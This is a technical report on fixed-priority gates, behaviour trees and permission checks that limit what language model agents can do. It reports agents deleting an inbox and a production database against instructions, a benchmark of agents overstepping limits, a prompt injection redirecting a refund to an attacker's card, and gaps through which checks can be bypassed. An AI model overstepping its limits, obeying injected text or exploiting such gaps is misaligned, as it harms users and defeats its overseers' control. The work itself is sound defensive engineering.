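# Fixed-Priority Control Architectures for Limiting What Language Model Agents Do

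## What does it mean to put fixed priorities above a language model?

A language model agent runs in a loop in which the model proposes an action, a program carries it out, and the model sees the result and proposes again. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and sort mailboxes, so a bad proposal can move money or delete data. A fixed-priority controller is one way to limit the damage. It is ordinary code, with nothing learned in it, that uses a ranking of rules or behaviours set in advance to decide which of the model's proposals take effect.

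Fixed priorities are much older than language models. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao et al., 2023) traces them to production systems, which are sets of rules that each pair a precondition with an action. The rules alone don't determine which action to take when two preconditions hold at once. In a thermostat that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1972, one rule calls for repairs and turns on electric heat below 32 degrees, and another turns on the furnace below 70 degrees if it is off. At 20 degrees with the furnace off, both rules apply. Markov algorithms (1954) resolve such conflicts by ranking the rules from top to bottom. A fixed-priority controller ranks an agent's actions in the same way.

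### The agent loop

For example, an online shop might have a service agent whose model has four tools, for looking up orders, issuing refunds, sending email and running scripts on sales data. The scaffold is the ordinary program around the model that builds its input, runs its tool calls and returns the results. At each turn, the scaffold sends the model the shop's instructions, the conversation so far and a description of each tool, including its name and arguments.

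A customer writes that the kettle in order 1182 arrived broken. The model cannot open the order database. It can only emit a tool call, a structured request for a program to run a named function with given arguments. Here, it requests the order lookup with the number 1182. The scaffold runs the lookup, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The model then proposes a refund. After the refund goes through, the model proposes a confirmation email. Finally, it answers in text without a tool call, which ends the loop.

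Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Ordinary code carries out each action the model proposes, so a check can be placed there before the action takes effect. Most tools run in the developer's own application, but Anthropic runs web search and a few others on its own servers. The application usually learns of those calls only after they have finished, too late for a check in the application to stop them. A ready-made loop can also remove the opportunity for a check. Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* describes one that runs each tool as soon as the model calls it, and advises developers who want human approval or conditional execution to drive the loop themselves.

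Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, a survey of the field, writes the loop with the check as a step of its own. In a simplified notation, the model $\pi$ receives at step $t$ an observation $o_t$ and some retrieved memory $m_t$, and then

$$p_t \sim \pi(o_t, m_t), \qquad a_t = V(p_t), \qquad E_{t+1} = \mathrm{Run}(a_t, E_t).$$

The model samples a candidate action $p_t$, the verifiers $V$ turn it into a validated action $a_t$, and only the validated action reaches the tools and changes the environment $E$. The formula allows any verifier, including a second language model. When the verifier is a fixed-priority controller, fixed code makes the final decision.

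### Ranked rules and the gate

The shop ranks four rules.

| Rank | Rule | Condition | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obey the stop signal | Staff have switched on the stop flag | The run ends |
| 2 | No refund above 500 without a person | The call is a refund, the amount exceeds 500, and no approval is on record | The scaffold holds the call and asks a member of staff |
| 3 | Email only addresses on the order | The call is an email and the recipient is not on the order | The scaffold refuses and tells the model why |
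| 4 | Serve the customer | Always true | The call runs |

A rule's condition is a test of the current state, the proposed action or the history that determines whether the rule applies. The upper three rows also name a fallback action, which the system takes when it refuses a proposal. Together the rows form a gate, a check that admits, changes or refuses each proposed action before the scaffold carries it out.

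Suppose the model proposes a refund of 120 for the kettle. The stop flag is off, the amount is under the limit and the call is not an email, so rule 4 applies and the refund runs. Later the customer complains that a whole kitchen order was spoiled, and the model proposes a refund of 740. Rule 2 applies, so the refund function doesn't start and the request goes to a member of staff. The model receives a message that the refund is waiting for approval, which it can pass on to the customer. If it proposes the 740 again with a more persuasive justification, the result will be the same, because the gate reads only the amount and the approval record.

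If $c_i(s,a,h)$ is true when rule $i$ applies to state $s$, action $a$ and history $h$, the deciding rule is $i^* = \min\{i : c_i(s,a,h)\}$. Rules 1 to 3 can only hold a call back, so their order never lets an extra call through. It only determines the fallback. For example, if the stop flag is on when the model proposes 740, the run ends and nobody receives a request for approval. The most important part of the ranking is that rule 4 comes below all the others, so a customer's gain, however large, never overrides rules 1 to 3.

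*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) built a gate of this form for the airline agent in τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Each check takes the tool's name, its arguments and the state of the database, and returns "allow" or "reject". The checks call no model and write no data. They run in order, and the first rejection blocks the call and returns its reason to the model in place of a result. The airline's tools accept any well-formed call, including calls that the airline's written policy forbids. With gpt-4o-mini, a small and by now old model, 78% of the observed failures produced a wrong database and no error message. Four checks raised the share of successful runs from 29.6% to 42.0%. They also rejected calls in 43 of 250 runs with the stronger gpt-5.2, though the paper did not replicate that part.

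Fixed checks can still be wrong. One of the four checks was right in all 161 of its rejections, but only 5% of another's rejections were correct. The design is also fail-open, so a check that crashes lets the call through. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gate that denies the call whenever the evidence is missing or malformed. A shop should prefer that behaviour for refunds.

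### Priority in the prompt, in the weights and in code

The shop could also have typed its four rules into the model's instructions, which would be prompted priority. Or the model's developer could have trained it to rank some instructions above others, which would be trained priority. The gate provides enforced priority. People use the word "guardrail" for all three, and confusing them causes problems.

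Sumers and colleagues describe a model's weights as a prioritization over possible outputs, given the prompt. A rule in the prompt changes the model's input, and training changes its weights. Both change the probability of each candidate action $p_t$. Enforced priority instead acts on the validation step in Xu's loop and leaves those probabilities unchanged.

A rule given in a prompt can be lost. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest what to delete from her inbox and to do nothing until she told it to. It started deleting. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her explanation that the large inbox had triggered compaction, which compresses older conversation to make room, and that in the process "it lost my original instruction." She typed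 "do not do that" and several variants, to no effect, and finally killed the processes on the machine itself. PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* reports that she never sent the single word "stop", though its writer was not sure the episode was genuine. Readers told her that this word is hard-coded, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. If they were right, one chat window carried both kinds of priority, because the longer phrases reached the model as more text to weigh, while the bare word would have reached program code. For that reason, the shop's stop signal is a flag outside the conversation.

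Rules in a prompt can also fail while they are still in the model's context. In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 took nine seconds to delete the production database and backups of PocketOS, which supplies software to rental firms. Cursor's system prompt and the company's own project rules both warned against destructive commands, but "both safeguards failed simultaneously", founder Jer Crane wrote in a post reproduced in HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*. The two were hardly independent safeguards, since the same model read both. The agent had found an access token, and no code restricted what that token could do. Crane rightly concluded in The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing."

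*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) systematically tested how often agents overstep their limits. Its benchmark has 286 tasks in which the limits followed only from natural-language instructions and the forbidden path was technically open. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and the lowest rate for any combination of model, scaffold and reasoning setting was 10.5%. More reasoning effort made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). The overall rate is a poor guide to everyday use, because the tasks were based on 44 documented oversteps and put some pressure on the agent. Some limits were also implicit. An agent asked to consult a forum has to infer that it may not post there, which is harder than recognizing a stated ban on refunds above 500.

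Stating the ranking in the prompt does not help either, at least for older models. *IHEval* (2025) added a paragraph that told models to put the system message first, then the user, then the conversation history and tool outputs, and found no noticeable improvement.

Training a model to follow the order works better than only stating it. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared a model trained on examples of such conflicts with a system message that stated the order, and the trained model was far more robust. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) formalizes the order now usually used as sys ≻ user ≻ history ≻ tool. This order ranks sources of text, whereas the shop ranks what may happen. A refund of 740 breaks rule 2 no matter who asks for it. The shop can put rule 2 in the system message, where the training protects it, but the model must still notice when a request conflicts with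 the rule, which can be hard. In the 2026 paper's example, the system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the organization, and the same email is plain data in one context and an implied request to share those details in another.

Models also learn fewer than five levels of privilege in training, and *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) calls it unclear whether they can generalize to more. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that even within the levels it has learned, a model can internally give the user's request more weight than the system's constraint. Trained priority is worth having because it makes bad proposals rarer, but it does not determine what happens to those that remain.

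Enforced priorities limit what an agent can do, and the rest of this report is about them. The documentation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also distinguishes enforcement from instruction. The program enforces the permission rules, testing those that deny before those that ask or allow, while instructions in the prompt only shape what the model tries to do.

Learned gates and model-written policies are borderline cases. A learned gate is in the right place, but a trained model decides what it allows. *Think Before You Act* (2026), for instance, combines a decision model that must pass a probability threshold with executable checks of the tool state, and only the executable checks are fixed in the sense meant here. In *Sapien* (2026), a language model writes a policy for each task from the user's request and the tool documentation before the agent starts, and an enforcer then holds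 every call to it. The policy binds the agent once written, but whether it sets a limit of 500 or 5,000 depends on how well the model drafted it.

### A gate or a planner

With a gate, the model proposes actions and code can veto them. Alternatively, code can decide when to call the model. A reactive planner rechecks its conditions at every step and runs the highest-ranked behaviour that applies, and calling the model is one of those behaviours. Behaviour trees are a common notation for such planners. In the shop, the planner would first check the stop flag, then whether a refund is waiting for approval, and only then whether a customer's message needs an answer. While the 740 refund is pending, the planner would not call the model about that order, so the model could not make a second proposal. Xu uses "planner" in nearly the opposite sense, for the component that drafts a plan, which in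 a language agent is typically the model itself.

A gate is easier than a planner to add to an existing agent because it needs only one point of interception. A planner requires someone to list the relevant situations beforehand, and Sumers and colleagues cite the need for many pre-specified rules as one reason earlier rule-based architectures lost popularity. A planner does control when the model runs, but it still needs a gate for what the model proposes.

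### Does the bound depend on the model?

Either design is attractive because its limit holds for every sequence of proposals, including those from a model misled by an instruction hidden in an email. Sankar and colleagues illustrate this with a retail agent much like the shop's. Without their gate, an instruction planted in a tool's output leads the agent to bill the price difference of an exchange to an attacker's gift card. The gate denies this call because the customer has not confirmed it and the card is not on the account. The agent then asks the customer, who confirms on a trusted screen, and the gate admits the reissued call.

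In their τ²-bench runs with five models, unguarded agents executed at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids, and guarded agents executed none. Any working gate would score zero on this measure, because the same policy defines the violations and determines what the gate blocks. A separate judge model, given the full written policy, provides a more informative comparison. It flagged 9.7% of the unguarded episodes and 6.5% of the guarded ones in which the agent received feedback on its denials. The judge makes mistakes, but the formal rules also left out part of what the retailer wanted. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) uses "certified" to mean only that a limit holds relative to fixed tests or under stated statistical assumptions, not that the agent is safe in every sense.

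The guarantee in *LEANGUARD* rests on two premises, neither of which is about the model. The gate's data must match the real state of affairs, and every consequential call must pass through the gate. A rule's bound can still depend on the model behaving well, even when the rule itself is fixed code, so each rule has to be checked for this. For example, the shop's agent can run scripts, but rule 3 tests only email calls. If the machine that runs the scripts can reach a mail server, rule 3 holds only as long as the model writes no script that sends mail.

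## How do priority hierarchies and reactive planners choose an action?

The shop's gate uses the simplest kind of ranking, a list that code reads from top to bottom. Roboticists have built several other kinds since the 1980s, because a robot must keep moving while its goals conflict. In some designs a higher rank means a more advanced skill, in others a step closer to the goal, and only in some a more important rule. Anyone who uses one of these designs to restrain a language model has to know what rank means in it.

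### Brooks's layers

Rodney Brooks introduced the subsumption architecture in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986). Other builders had split a robot's control program into a chain of stages, from sensing through mapping and planning to motor control, and the robot could not run until every stage was built. Brooks split the program by task. Level 0 avoids contact with objects, level 1 wanders, level 2 heads for distant places that look reachable, and five further levels add abilities such as map-making and reasoning about how objects behave. The builder debugs level 0 as a complete control system, never alters it again, and adds level 1 on top.

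Each layer consists of small modules that send one another messages over wires, with no shared memory and no central module. A higher layer can interfere with a lower one through inhibition, which blocks a module's output for a set time, or suppression, which replaces a module's usual input with another message. For example, a level 1 module called Avoid suppresses the commands that would otherwise reach the level 0 module Turn. O'Reilly (2005) points out in *Control Arbitration*, a lecture at MIT, that the node where two such wires meet does not process the content of the messages. The higher layer's message takes priority because of where its wire ends.

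Higher layers therefore override lower ones, and obstacle avoidance is at the bottom, so the architecture does not by itself rank safety first. At level 0, a module called Runaway steers the robot away from nearby objects. Level 1 adds Wander, which picks a new heading about every ten seconds, and Avoid, which adjusts that heading to steer around obstacles. Whenever Avoid issues a command, it suppresses Runaway's. The robot still avoids obstacles, but only because Brooks included them in Avoid's calculation. A module that ignored obstacles would also have suppressed Runaway if it were connected to the same wire. *Logic-Based Subsumption Architecture* (Amir and Maynard-Reid, 1999) rebuilds the design in formal logic and keeps this direction of override. Its lower layers make default assumptions, which the conclusions of higher layers retract.

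Brooks's robot had one reflex that nothing overrode. A level 0 module called Collide halted forward motion when the sonar detected an object directly ahead, and neither of the two higher layers connected to its halt line. The robot ran for several hours without a collision, although the moving obstacles it met were deliberately slow. The reflex was protected by the way Brooks wired the robot, and to keep it protected, later designers would also have to avoid connecting new layers to the halt line.

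Avoidance is at the bottom to make the system robust. If a higher layer produces nothing in time, the lower layers keep running because nothing suppresses them. This helps when the more capable part of a system stops responding, but not when it produces a bad command. If a language model were the top layer of the shop's agent, the simpler behaviours would keep running after the model crashed, but a proposal to refund 740 would replace whatever they had been about to do. The shop needs simple code to override the more capable component, as in control engineering's Simplex architecture.

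Subsumption has also scaled poorly. O'Reilly notes that priorities become hard to decide in larger architectures, and Allgeuer and Behnke (2018) report in *Hierarchical and State-based Architectures for Robot Behavior Planning and Control* that subsumption proved difficult to adapt to more complex systems.

### Teleo-reactive programs

Nilsson, in *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control* (1994), replaced the wires with an ordered list of conditions $K_i$ and actions $a_i$:

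$$K_1 \to a_1, \quad K_2 \to a_2, \quad \dots, \quad K_m \to a_m.$$

A teleo-reactive program scans its list of conditions from the top and executes the action of the first true one. The shop's gate picks its deciding rule the same way, but once per proposal. The teleo-reactive program evaluates its conditions continuously, and its actions can be durative, meaning they continue until a different condition becomes the first true one. An action can itself be another such list. The program keeps checking the conditions at every level, so a change at a higher level redirects everything below it.

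Nilsson's program for driving a robot to a location has three lines:

1. If the robot is at the location, do nothing.
2. If it is facing the location, move forward.
3. Otherwise, rotate.

A robot that starts facing the wrong way rotates until line 2 applies, then moves until line 1 does. If somebody turns it away from the location when it is halfway there, line 2 no longer applies and the robot rotates again, without special recovery code. If somebody carries it to the location, it stops.

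The programmer writes such a list backwards from the goal. $K_1$ is the goal, and each action further down should normally make some condition above it true. Nilsson calls this the regression property. A list is complete if every situation satisfies at least one of its conditions. A list with both properties always reaches its goal if there are no sensing or execution errors, and occasional errors only delay it.

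Rules in these programs are ranked by closeness to the goal, which is why "do nothing" comes first. The robot is guaranteed to reach the goal, but it may hit things on the way. Nilsson left prohibitions to future work, asking whether a program could keep certain conditions from coming true while it pursued others. A programmer can write "if a person is within a metre, stop" above the goal. But stopping doesn't bring about any higher condition, so the list loses the regression property and the guarantee that depends on it. A person who never steps aside can keep the robot waiting forever. With any rule that can hold an agent back, reaching the goal is likewise no longer guaranteed.

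### POSH plans and the Instinct planner

A robot with several goals also has to decide which to pursue. Joanna Bryson's POSH plans (for "parallel-rooted, ordered, slip-stack hierarchical") put a ranking of goals above the rankings of steps. *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection* describes the smallest structure in these plans as an action pattern, a fixed sequence of actions. A competence, much like a teleo-reactive list, runs its highest-ranked element whose trigger is true. The top element usually just detects that the goal has been reached.

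The drive collection is the root of the hierarchy and ranks the agent's drives, such as fleeing or feeding. According to Bryson (2005), in *Drive Collections*, it is the only element that executes on every cycle, and it has no goal that would end it. On each cycle it picks the highest-ranked drive whose trigger is true, and that drive resumes its own plan where it left off. The "slip-stack" keeps a drive from following an outdated plan. When a competence selects an element, that element replaces the competence as the drive's current focus. When the element ends, the drive returns to its own root and remakes the decisions that led to that element.

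Rank does mean importance here. The animal that Bryson programmed for a simulated world gives fleeing the highest priority, then mating, and sleeps only when no higher-priority behavior applies.

Wortham, Gaudl and Bryson (2019), in *Instinct*, fitted a planner of this type into the 8 KB memory of a small robot. Each drive has a priority, a releaser (a condition on sensory input) and a maximum frequency, and only one drive can be active per cycle. A long action immediately returns "in progress" instead of making the planner wait, so a higher-priority drive can take over on the next cycle. In the experiments, the planner generally ran eight cycles a second. However, while an action pattern runs, the planner briefly ignores sensory input at the level just above it, so long actions don't belong in action patterns. If the shop wrote "refund, then send the confirmation" as an action pattern, nothing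 at that level would check whether the refund was still in order before the email went out.

### Behaviour trees

Behaviour trees came from game AI and later moved into robotics (*A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*, 2020). The root of a tree repeatedly sends out a signal called a tick, which the inner nodes pass down to the leaves. According to the textbook *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017), a node executes only when it receives ticks, and it immediately returns Success to its parent if it has achieved its goal, Running if it is still under way, and Failure otherwise.

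The leaves are Conditions and Actions. An Action carries out a task and can return any of the three statuses. A Condition tests whether something is true and never returns Running, as *A Behavior Tree-inspired programming language for autonomous agents* (2024) states. Three types of inner node direct the ticks.

| Node | How it ticks its children | Success | Failure | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
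| Sequence | From left to right, until one returns Failure or Running | All children succeed | A child fails | A child is running |
| Fallback | From left to right, until one returns Success or Running | A child succeeds | All children fail | A child is running |
| Parallel, with $N$ children and threshold $M$ | Moves on even while a child is running | $M$ children succeed | $N-M+1$ children fail | Otherwise |

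A Parallel node fails once so many children have failed that $M$ successes are no longer possible. With three children and a threshold of two, for instance, it fails when two children fail. The textbook adds a fourth type, the Decorator, which has a single child and changes how that child runs or what it returns.

Priority runs from left to right. A Fallback moves to the next child only if everything further left has failed, which is why some authors call it a "priority selector". In a Sequence, a child on the left can veto those to its right, so a Condition placed before an Action guards it. (A Fallback node is a different thing from a fallback action.)

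Versions of behaviour trees differ in what a node does after a child returns Running, and this affects safety. In *A Toolchain to Design, Execute, and Monitor Robots Behaviors* (2021), the node keeps ticking every child up to the running one, and a running Action aborts if it stops receiving ticks. *Adaptive Manipulation using Behavior Trees* (2024) reserves that behaviour for nodes it labels "reactive". Its plain Sequence and Fallback skip the earlier children on the next tick and go straight to the running one. A tree built from plain nodes can therefore fail to respond to a stop signal until the current task has finished, even if its design looks correct.

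### Three ticks in the shop

The shop could write its four rules as a tree with reactive nodes and run one tree for each conversation. The scaffold stores the model's latest proposal as the pending call.

```
Fallback
├─ 1  Sequence:  stop flag on?  →  end the run
├─ 2  Sequence:  refund above 500 without approval?  →  hold it and ask staff
├─ 3  Sequence:  email to an address not on the order?  →  refuse it and tell the model
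└─ 4  Serve the customer:  run the pending call, or call the model if there is none
```

Suppose the model has proposed the refund of 740 for the spoiled kitchen order.

| Tick | What has changed | Branch 1 | Branch 2 | Branch 3 | Branch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The 740 refund is pending | Failure | Running | No tick | No tick |
| 2 | Staff have approved it | Failure | Failure | Failure | Running |
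| 3 | Staff have switched on the stop flag | Success | No tick | No tick | Halted |

On the first tick, the stop flag is off, so the Condition in branch 1 fails and the Fallback moves on to branch 2. The Condition there succeeds, and the Action beside it sends the request to staff and returns Running. The Fallback then returns Running without ticking the branches further right, so the tree does not call the model while the request is open.

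By the second tick, an approval is on record. The Condition in branch 2 now fails, which ends the wait. The call isn't an email, so branch 3 also fails. Branch 4 sends the refund to the payment provider and returns Running while the provider processes it.

Before the third tick, a staff member notices a problem with the order and turns on the stop flag. Branch 1 succeeds, and the Fallback halts the refund running in branch 4. *Execution Semantics of Behavior Trees in Robotic Applications* (2024) specifies that when a child of a reactive Fallback returns Success or Running, the node halts all remaining children that are not idle. A plain Fallback would have gone directly to branch 4 on the third tick, and the refund would have continued.

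When the tree halts the refund Action, the payment may still go through because the payment provider may already have the request. The refund function therefore needs code that runs when it is halted, to cancel the payment if possible or otherwise record that it went through.

The tree can also pay a large refund without approval. Suppose the messaging service is down on the first tick, so the Action that asks staff returns Failure. Branch 2 then fails, as it would if the refund were small, and the Fallback moves right until branch 4 pays out the 740. The Fallback node receives the same Failure whether a rule does not apply or its response failed. The shop can prevent this by repeating the test inside branch 4, in a Sequence that runs a refund only if the amount is at most 500 or an approval is on record. A broken messaging service then only delays the refund. The email rule needs the same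 guard.

### Fixed order, votes and urgency scores

A controller could also take every behaviour into account. O'Reilly lists averaging, taking turns, voting and urgency as ways to settle a conflict. Averaging can work for steering, where a heading between two others may suit both behaviours, but it makes little sense for tool calls. If one behaviour calls for a refund of 740 and another calls for none, a refund of 370 satisfies neither.

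With weighted voting, behaviour $j$ gives each candidate action $a$ a vote $v_j(a)$, and the controller picks

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_j w_j\, v_j(a).$$

Suppose votes are 0 or 1 and a prohibition has weight 5. Two behaviours of weight 2 cannot outvote it, but three can, so a developer who adds a harmless third behaviour may switch off a safety rule without editing it. Weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 would prevent this, because each exceeds the sum of all the smaller ones, but the vote then reproduces a fixed order. A fixed list is much easier to analyse, because a new rule at the bottom can only affect cases that no earlier rule has decided.

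Urgency scores let the ranking change as the program runs. In a design by Pattie Maes that O'Reilly describes, activation spreads through a network of behaviours, and the most active one that can execute and passes a threshold wins. Allgeuer and Behnke report that such networks are hard to tune and grow large on real problems. O'Reilly warns that variable-priority schemes are hard to predict from their code. The designer must find every condition that affects the order, rule out ties and watch for circular priorities. O'Reilly also quotes the roboticist Joseph Jones, who wrote that, given a well-reasoned breakdown of the problem, "a fixed-priority scheme can almost always be engineered to accomplish a ...". Language models add another problem, because a model that supplies the urgency score can win any conflict by giving a high number.

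The argument for voting is that it uses more information, and that an action that serves two goals at once can be better than one that serves only the top goal. Bryson tested how much this helps in Toby Tyrrell's simulated world, where a small animal has to eat, avoid predators, keep clean, find its den at night and mate. Tyrrell's preferred controller, the Extended Rosenblatt and Payton architecture (ERP), runs all its elements in parallel and weights their recommendations. Bryson's controller, Edmund, uses a POSH plan. The score is the average number of times the animal mates in its lifetime.

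| World | Edmund | ERP | Edmund, scarce food | ERP, scarce food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Altered visibility | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| Worse navigation | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
| Altered movement and energy costs | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

Edmund did better in three of the four worlds, and by a wide margin when food was scarce. It was also far simpler, with 26 thresholds against ERP's 264 weights. The comparison wasn't quite even, because Bryson refined Edmund's plan by watching the animal in the simulator and chose its thresholds from 4,400 trial runs, while ERP ran as Tyrrell had left it. The experiment still undermines the claim that a ranked hierarchy must perform badly in a fast-changing world. But it measured how well the animal lived, and a shop choosing a fixed order for its refund rule cares more about what the agent can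 never do.

Even fixed lists can surprise their designers. Wortham and colleagues' robot sometimes hit an obstacle it should have avoided, and they couldn't easily reproduce the fault. A live trace of the planner's decisions showed that an interaction between two drives caused it.

### Starvation

A behaviour never runs if a higher-priority one always applies. Wortham and colleagues give the example of a robot that gives recharging a medium priority. On a quiet day it returns to its charger when the battery is at around 50%, but on a busy day higher-priority drives keep it away until the battery is nearly empty.

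Their remedy is to raise the priority of recharging as the charge falls, moving it to the top if the charge reaches a critical level such as 10%. This works, but it brings back the variable priorities that O'Reilly warns about. A designer can get the same effect with a fixed order by listing the behaviour twice, at the top with the condition "below 10%" and further down with "below 50%". The list is longer, but a reader can still see which rule takes priority.

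Another remedy is to limit how often a high-ranked behaviour may run. In Bryson's simulation, the drives for going home and for looking around each pause for at least five cycles after they fire, so that lower drives can run. The drive for fleeing has no such pause. Similarly, the shop can let a task such as checking for new messages skip a few cycles, but a stop rule should be able to fire on every cycle. Where several tasks compete for the same arm or sensor, TeleoR, an extension of Nilsson's language, offers task-atomic procedures. According to Edinburgh Robotics' *Programming Robotic Agents*, these let tasks share resources without starvation or deadlock.

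The shop's tree can starve too. If nobody answers the request about the 740, branch 2 keeps returning Running and the customer never gets another reply. A timeout solves this, but the designer has to choose what happens when it expires. If the Action returns Failure after an hour, the Fallback moves right, and without the guard in branch 4 the tree pays the refund even though nobody answered the request. The timeout should instead cancel the pending call and record the reason. On the next tick, branch 4 calls the model, which can tell the customer about the delay.

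Brooks's robot escapes deadlock in a similar way. When a sonar error leads it to choose a destination behind a wall, the pull of the destination and the push of the wall nearly cancel out, and the robot stands still. A module called Whenlook detects that the robot has been idle for a few seconds and starts a search for a new route.

A behaviour that repeats endlessly also blocks those below it. Bryson (2005) describes a plan for a monkey that gets a banana, peels it and eats it. The plan loops if a larger monkey takes every peeled banana, so each element can have a retry limit after which it no longer fires. A language model that keeps proposing a refused email can cause a similar loop in the shop's tree. The scaffold could hand the conversation to a person after, say, three refusals. The limit must apply to the model's attempts, not to the rule that refuses them, because a rule that expired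 after three refusals would let the fourth email through.

### Oscillation and bad sensing

A controller that rechecks its conditions at every step can also switch back and forth without getting anything done. If a robot recharges whenever its battery is below 50%, it leaves the charger at 51% and returns moments later. The usual fix is a latch, also called hysteresis, which sets different thresholds for starting and stopping, such as starting to charge at 20% and stopping at 80%. Nilsson assumes some hysteresis in the conditions of his examples for this reason. Instinct also has a separate setting for a drive that a higher-priority one has interrupted, so that a brief interruption needn't make the robot abandon its task.

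An action can make its own condition false, and Nilsson warns that this is likely when the condition is too restrictive. Suppose the shop adds a rule that pauses refunds while more than 5% of recent ones have failed. Once the pause begins, no refunds fail, so the failure rate drops to zero and refunds resume and fail again. A minimum pause of half an hour would dampen the cycle.

A latch makes the controller act on old information, so a latch in a safety rule should keep only restrictions in place, never permissions. The shop loses some goodwill if refunds stay paused for longer than necessary, but it could lose 740 if an approval stays valid after staff have withdrawn it.

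A fixed priority order depends on the conditions that trigger each behaviour, and errors in the conditions near the top do the most damage. Bryson's simulated animal often perceives predators that aren't there. When it fled too readily, it rarely mated, and when it didn't flee readily enough, it died early. Reordering the drives could not solve this, so Bryson searched for better thresholds by running thousands of simulations. Voting has an advantage here because other behaviours can outvote one that relies on a faulty sensor, whereas in a fixed list a false alarm at the top overrides everything below it.

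The shop's conditions are easier to test than whether a predator is in view, because the refund amount and the approval are fields in a database, but they can still be wrong. If the approval record includes the order but not the amount, an approval for a refund of 740 also covers a later refund of 7,400 on the same order, and the tree will pay it although no rule has failed.

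## Where do fixed rules sit in a tool-using agent, and which rule wins?

The shop's rules have one author and are enforced at one point. In a commercial scaffold, code can stop a call at several points, and an employer, a project and a user may all have written rules that apply to it, so each product needs a fixed way to decide which rule wins when they conflict. Claude Code, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and Amazon's AgentCore, a platform for running agents, all document how they do this. Because these products change from month to month, the descriptions below follow the documentation of late November 2026 for Claude Code and AgentCore and of January to June 2026 for Codex, unless another date is given.

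### Four places to stop a call

Suppose the shop's agent is about to propose the refund of 740 again. Code can intervene at four places, with different information available at each.

| Place | When it acts | Information available | Information missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Before the model proposes anything | Tool names and the standing rules | The arguments of the call |
| Check in the scaffold | After the proposal | Tool name, arguments, session settings | What a program will do once it runs |
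| Gateway | On the way to a remote tool | The request and the user's identity | What the agent does on its own machine |
| Sandbox | While a local command runs | The files and network hosts that its processes use | What the action means, such as whose money it moves |

The scaffold can leave a tool out of the list it sends to the model. In Claude Code, a deny rule that consists only of a tool's name does this. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes how AgentCore's gateway works out which tools the current policies would deny in every case and omits them when an agent requests the list. The model hasn't yet chosen any arguments for a call at this point, so the shop could hide refunds altogether but not just refunds above 500. The later checks still have to refuse calls to hidden tools, because a model can emit a tool's name by guessing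 it or after seeing it earlier in the conversation. AWS therefore goes a little far in claiming that an agent can't attempt to invoke a tool it doesn't know exists.

Once the model has proposed the refund, the scaffold can check the tool's name and every argument. Developers can add their own code at this point. In Claude Code, they do this with hooks, which are programs that receive a description of the call. One type of hook runs before each tool call, and another runs afterwards, when it is too late to stop the call. The arguments include everything that matters about a refund, but may include very little of what a script will do. Anthropic warns that its rules against reading a file don't cover a Python script that opens the file itself.

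After this check, the call takes one of two routes. A refund tool usually runs on another machine, and the shop can put a gateway between the agent and the tool, a separate service that inspects each remote call. AgentCore's gateway blocks every call unless a policy permits it. AWS argues for putting checks there because the model's plan can't be trusted, and because checks scattered through the code of many agents and tools are hard to audit. AWS sells the gateway, but the argument is sound for any company with more than a few agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* adds that enforcement stays reliable however the agent was built. But the gateway only checks calls that pass through it, so it has no effect on a shell command on the agent's own machine, or on a remote tool that the agent can reach some other way.

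A gateway rule can combine data from two sources that deserve different amounts of trust. One of AWS's example policies permits a bulk discount for Platinum customers who order at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited editions or seasonal specials. The customer's tier comes from a login token, which the model cannot alter, but the quantity and product types come from the model's own tool call. As AWS points out, the policy rejects any value outside the permitted range, but a value within the range can still be false. With a refund, the amount the policy checks is the amount the tool pays. A list of product types only describes the order, so if the model leaves out "limited edition" and the discount tool doesn't look up the order, the policy permits the discount. Claude Code has a related gap. Its rules can test an argument, but Anthropic notes that such a rule never matches a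 call that omits the argument.

A local command instead runs in the sandbox, which Claude Code builds with the operating system's isolation tools, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Anthropic states that all child processes inherit the restrictions, so a script can't escape them by starting another program. According to Anthropic in July 2026, a sandboxed command can by default write only to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added. Its internet traffic must pass through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox.

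This stops a sandboxed script from getting around the shop's email rule by connecting to a mail server, unless the server's domain is on the permitted list. The proxy reads only the requested hostname and doesn't decrypt the traffic, so if the list includes a web service that can send messages, the script can still send one through it.

The sandbox is also limited to shell commands. Claude Code's built-in file tools, hooks and any external tool servers run outside it. To contain them all within one boundary, Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container or similar enclosure. A sandboxed command can still delete the working directory. By default, Claude Code can also retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox, sometimes without a prompt, but a strict mode disables this.

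### Claude Code's six steps

Anthropic sets out the order in which Claude Code checks a call:

1. Hooks can deny the call or pass it on.
2. Deny rules block any call that matches.
3. Ask rules send a matching call to a person, or to the application that runs the agent.
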